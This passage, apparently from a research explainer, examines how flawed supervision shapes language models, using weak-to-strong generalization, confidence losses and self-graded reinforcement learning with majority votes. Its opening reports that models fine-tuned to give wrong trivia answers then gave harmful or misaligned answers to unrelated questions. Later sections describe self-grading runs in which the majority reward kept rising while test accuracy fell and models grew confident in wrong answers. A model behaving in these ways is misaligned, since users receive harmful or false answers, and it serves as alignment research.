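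Another of their experiments is closer to the Canberra example. They trained GPT-4.1 to give confident wrong answers to trivia questions, under a system prompt stating that the model answers trivia incorrectly and everything else truthfully. With the same prompt at test time, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 11.6% of unrelated questions if it had been trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if trained on another model's. For DeepSeek-V3.1, training on the reasoning as well as the wrong answers reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%, perhaps because the reasoning repeated that the user had asked for wrong answers.

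These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and Dubiński and colleagues leave testing under full reinforcement learning to future work. Reward training uses the model's own responses, usually with reasoning, and both features reduced the problem in these experiments. Still, giving the model permission to answer Sydney may limit the spread of bad behaviour mainly in prompts unlike the one containing that permission.

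## Can a model's own knowledge correct a flawed supervisor?

If the people or programs supervising a model treat Sydney as the capital of Australia, they can't provide a reward that favors the correct answer. The correction would have to come from the model, which may already have learned that the capital is Canberra. Researchers have tried to get such corrections by training models on a weaker model's labels and by letting models grade themselves.

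### Learning from a weaker supervisor

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied how people might one day supervise models that know more than they do. They used a small language model in place of the person. For each task, they fine-tuned the small model on correct labels for part of the data and had it label the rest. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels. As a ceiling for the student's performance, they used the same large model trained on correct labels. All the models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute.

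The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}.$$

The PGR is 50% if the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student reaches 75%, and the ceiling is 90%. A student that copied every one of the supervisor's labels would have a PGR of zero.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning |
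|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Choosing the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models are close in size |
| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | About 10%, almost never over 20% |

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors. But in chess, some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without any fine-tuning, so flawed labels can also keep a model from using what it knows. The reward modelling result, which matters most for RLHF, suggests that a reward model trained on unreliable judgements will mostly reproduce them, however much its base model knows. Burns and colleagues didn't train a policy against these reward models.

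Different remedies helped with different tasks. In chess, training a series of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before, worked better than training the largest model directly on the smallest model's labels. This method helped little on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. For reward modelling, it helped to first train the student to predict the text of the responses, without showing it which ones people preferred. This raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by 10 to 20 percentage points.

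### Copying mistakes, and a way to resist

With unlimited data, a student trained in the ordinary way should learn to reproduce its supervisor, including the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this with limited data. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before one full pass through the dataset. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks by 15 points, but finding that peak requires correct labels. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones.

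To reduce the copying, the researchers added a confidence loss, which mixes the supervisor's label with the student's own answer. If $s$ is the supervisor's probability that a statement is true and $\hat{p}$ is the student's current answer, rounded to 0 or 1, the student trains towards

$$(1-\alpha)\,s + \alpha\,\hat{p}.$$

For the largest students, the weight α rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. The cutoff for rounding splits each batch in half, because the tasks have equal numbers of true and false statements.

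Suppose the statement is "Canberra is the capital of Australia". The supervisor gives it a 10% probability of being true, but the student classifies it as true. At the start, the target is 0.1, which pushes the student towards the supervisor's mistake. Once α reaches 0.75, the target is 0.775, which favours the student's answer. The target passes 0.5 about 12% of the way through training. If the student has already switched its answer by then, the loss reinforces the mistake.

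With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning for smaller students, and it sometimes had little effect or hurt performance when the two models were close in size. This makes sense because the loss doesn't depend on which model is right. If the supervisor assigns a true statement a probability of 90% and the student wrongly rejects it, the training target is 22.5%, and the student keeps its error.

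A variant multiplies the supervisor's and student's probabilities and rescales them, much as the ideal RLHF policy multiplies the prior by a factor that depends on the reward. If the supervisor gives Canberra 10% and the student gives it 80%, the target is 31%. The target favors the more confident model's answer, which here is the supervisor's. The variant beat ordinary fine-tuning on two language tasks but did worse than the main confidence loss, which rounds the student's answer and then ignores how sure the student was.

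There is also some evidence that training on partly wrong labels can make the right answers easier to read from the student's activations, even though the student doesn't always give them. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to fit linear probes to the models' final activations. On average, these probes were right 72% of the time on the original models and 78% of the time after the models had been fine-tuned on the weak supervisor's labels. The 78% was also clearly higher than the accuracy of the fine-tuned models' own answers.

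### Which mistakes a student can correct

A weak model tends to make the same mistake whenever it sees the same question, so its mistakes are not random noise. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) conclude that a student model will correct such mistakes if it can't fit them without making further errors elsewhere.

Suppose a supervisor labels 100 wordings of a question about Australia's capital, answering Canberra for 70 and Sydney for 30. A student that treats all the wordings alike has to give them all the same answer. It learns to answer Canberra because that matches more of the labels, so its accuracy is 100% even though only 70% of its labels were right. A student that could easily tell the 30 mislabeled wordings from the rest would copy all the mistakes.

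Lang and colleagues call the property that makes this work expansion. Take any sufficiently large group $U$ of wrongly labelled examples, and let $N(U)$ be their neighbours, such as paraphrases. Expansion requires

$$P\big(N(U) \mid \text{rightly labelled}\big) > c\,P\big(U \mid \text{wrongly labelled}\big).$$

With $c = 0.8$, for instance, any half of the wrongly labelled examples must together neighbour more than 40% of the correctly labelled ones. The student must also give most examples the same answer it gives most of their neighbours, and the supervisor must label more than half of each class correctly.

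Two students can therefore learn different things from the same labels. In Lang and colleagues' example, a simple rule marks documents containing "incredible" as positive and those containing "horrible" as negative. A student that only counts words can reproduce the rule exactly by learning to look for these two words. A student built on a pretrained representation of the text did better than the rule and also handled documents that contained neither word.

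Expansion fails if the supervisor's mistakes follow a simple pattern. A supervisor that always names a country's largest city as its capital will be right about France and Japan and wrong about Australia and Canada. The student already knows which cities are largest, so it can easily fit every label, and even a very knowledgeable student could learn the wrong rule. This is consistent with early experiments by Burns and colleagues, in which supervisors whose errors were harder to imitate produced better students, although the confidence loss could help even when the errors were easy to imitate.

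### When the model grades itself

Developers can also do without a supervisor and reward a model for giving consistent answers. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models answer each test question 64 times, treated the most common answer as correct, and used GRPO to reward responses that matched it. Training did not use the real answers. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2%. Llama 3.1 8B's average over four benchmarks rose from 26.8% to 35.0%.

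Some of these gains probably came from better-organised responses. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500, a lower percentage than at medium difficulty. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71.2% of them in an average of 624 tokens. The model almost certainly knew the mathematics for the easiest problems already, so it may just have learned to stop when it had the answer.

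When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were right. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". A reward is right if it gives 1 to a correct response or 0 to a wrong one, and most wrong responses don't match the majority even when the majority is wrong. Suppose a model with little idea of Australia's capital answers ten times:

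| Answer | Responses | Reward for each | Is the reward right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne, the most common answer | 2 | 1 | No |
| Canberra | 1 | 0 | No |
| Seven other cities | 1 each | 0 | Yes |

The label is wrong, but seven of the ten rewards are right. In general, if a share $m$ of responses match a wrong majority and a share $c$ are correct, the share of right rewards is $1-m-c$. When the majority is correct, every reward is right. The AIME figures therefore imply

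$$0.37 + 0.63\,(1-m-c) = 0.92,$$

so $m+c$ averaged about 13% on the questions where the majority was wrong. That is plausible, because the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the model's responses overall.

The figure of 92% is only about five percentage points higher than a verifier would get by rejecting every response, because the model was right about 13% of the time. Such a verifier would have taught the model nothing. In the table, GRPO would give each Melbourne response an advantage of 2 and Canberra −0.5, which moves the policy towards Melbourne even though seven of the rewards are right.

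The improvement is easier to explain by looking at the model's most common answer to each question. That answer was correct for 37% of the questions, even though only about 13% of the model's responses were correct overall. If the model always gave its most common answer, its accuracy would rise to about 37%, close to the 40.2% it reached.

### From majority to certainty

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that majority voting drives a policy towards always giving its initial majority answer. The proof assumes that this answer stays in the majority and that each update makes it more likely.

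Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia answers Sydney 60% of the time and Canberra, the correct answer, 40%. With β = 1, the ideal update multiplies the odds of Sydney by 2.7, which raises its probability to 80%. If the KL penalty were measured from the base model and the reward stayed the same, training would stop there. In the proof, however, the penalty is measured from the latest policy in each round, so the next two ideal updates raise Sydney to 92% and then 97% without any new evidence about Australia.

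To see whether this happens in practice, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward for confident responses. For 22 of the problems, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and training only made the model more confident in it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

Training on one problem also affected others. He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of six problems for which its most confident response was usually wrong. Each time, it learned to solve the same two other problems. Both had also changed from wrong to right in the first experiment, so they may have been unusually easy to correct. Effects like this could explain how some of Zuo and colleagues' models surpassed their initial majority. On AMC, another set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended more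 than 20 points above it.

### Why the gains don't last

In longer runs on about 17,000 problems, He and colleagues found that majority voting at first matched or beat training on the correct answers. Test accuracy then fell while the majority reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of these runs, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. Changing the training settings delayed the decline, but even the most stable combination of settings collapsed by about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

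The share of right rewards would fall somewhat even if the majority answers stayed as accurate as before. When the majority is wrong, a wrong answer that differs from it is still scored correctly, and there are fewer such answers as the policy becomes more uniform. If all ten responses in the earlier example had been "Melbourne", every reward would have been wrong. The share of right rewards therefore approaches the share of questions with a correct majority. But accuracy on the test problems also fell, so the model itself had got worse.

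Other rewards for self-confidence fail in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response favours short responses, so the model learns to write very little. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting and with self-certainty, which rewards token distributions that are far from uniform.

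An average score can hide the damage. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that its three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while average accuracy on single attempts stayed flat or rose. The proposed remedy monitors how large the majority is for each problem and how often the majority answer changes. These figures can show that a problem is unstable, but they can't distinguish a large, steady majority for a wrong answer (Sydney) from one for the correct answer (Canberra).

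Self-grading still has uses. He et al. found that training on small, narrow datasets avoided collapse, even when the model's initial preferences were all wrong. They also found that the number of steps before collapse predicts how much a model will gain from ordinary reward training, so developers can test a base model this way with little compute.

### A few outside checks

Gupta and Joshi describe several ways to keep self-grading accurate with limited outside help. In one study, a majority answer had to pass a check in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The resulting models did about as well as models trained on correct answers, with averages of 35.40 and 35.56 over nine benchmarks in one case. Lean checks proofs very reliably, but a model must first translate the problem and answer into formal statements, and only 84.5% of the answers that passed the whole process were right.

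In another study, developers obtained correct labels for 20% of the problems. This prevented collapse when they chose the problems carefully but not when they chose at random, because a label changes the reward only if the model's majority answer is wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the majority answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of AIME 2024 problems. On a set like MATH-500, about three in four random labels would only confirm the majority answer.

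Even a poor checker can help if it adds information. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool to check responses before the majority vote, so that a wrong answer doesn't win just because it is common. Gupta and Joshi report that 25% to 39% of the responses this checker accepted were correct. Giving accepted responses more weight still beat plain majority voting for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

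Suppose that 12 of 50 responses give the same wrong answer, 10 are correct and the other 28 are scattered. If the checker accepts half of the correct responses and a quarter of the wrong ones, it accepts 15 responses, of which only 5 are correct. If each accepted response counts as three votes and each rejected one as one vote, the correct answer still beats the common wrong answer by 20 votes to 18. Counting only the accepted responses did worse in the study, perhaps because it leaves too few votes on some questions.

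Methods without an outside signal can delay a collapse, but Gupta and Joshi note that these methods can't correct a consensus that is consistently wrong. Mathematics suits outside checks because verifying a solution is often easier than finding it. But to check a fact such as Australia's capital, a checker has to know the answer or look it up.

### When agreement is the danger

Whether a model should defer to its own knowledge depends on how accurate it is compared with its supervisor, and on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose they answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and the model gets 80 right and the supervisor 60:

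| Result | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 48 | 60 |
| Only the model right | 32 | 20 |
| Only the supervisor right | 12 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 20 |

If the model's and the supervisor's mistakes are independent, the model is right in 73% of their disagreements, so it should usually keep its answer. If their accuracies were swapped, the model would be right in only 27%, and a confidence loss would do harm. A developer could find out which case applies by testing both on a small set of questions with reliable answers.

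In the right-hand column, the model makes 20 mistakes, and the supervisor makes the same 20 plus 20 more. The model is right whenever the two disagree, so a test on disagreements alone would suggest that it can be trusted completely. But all 20 of the model's mistakes are on questions where the two agree. Neither the confidence loss nor majority voting will correct them, and a developer who requests outside labels only for disagreements won't find them. Some of the labels should therefore go to questions on which the model and its supervisor agree.

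Shared mistakes may be more common with human supervisors than with the small models in these experiments. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, which would make human errors easy to copy. Misconceptions common among raters, such as the belief that Sydney is Australia's capital, are also likely to be common in the pretraining text.
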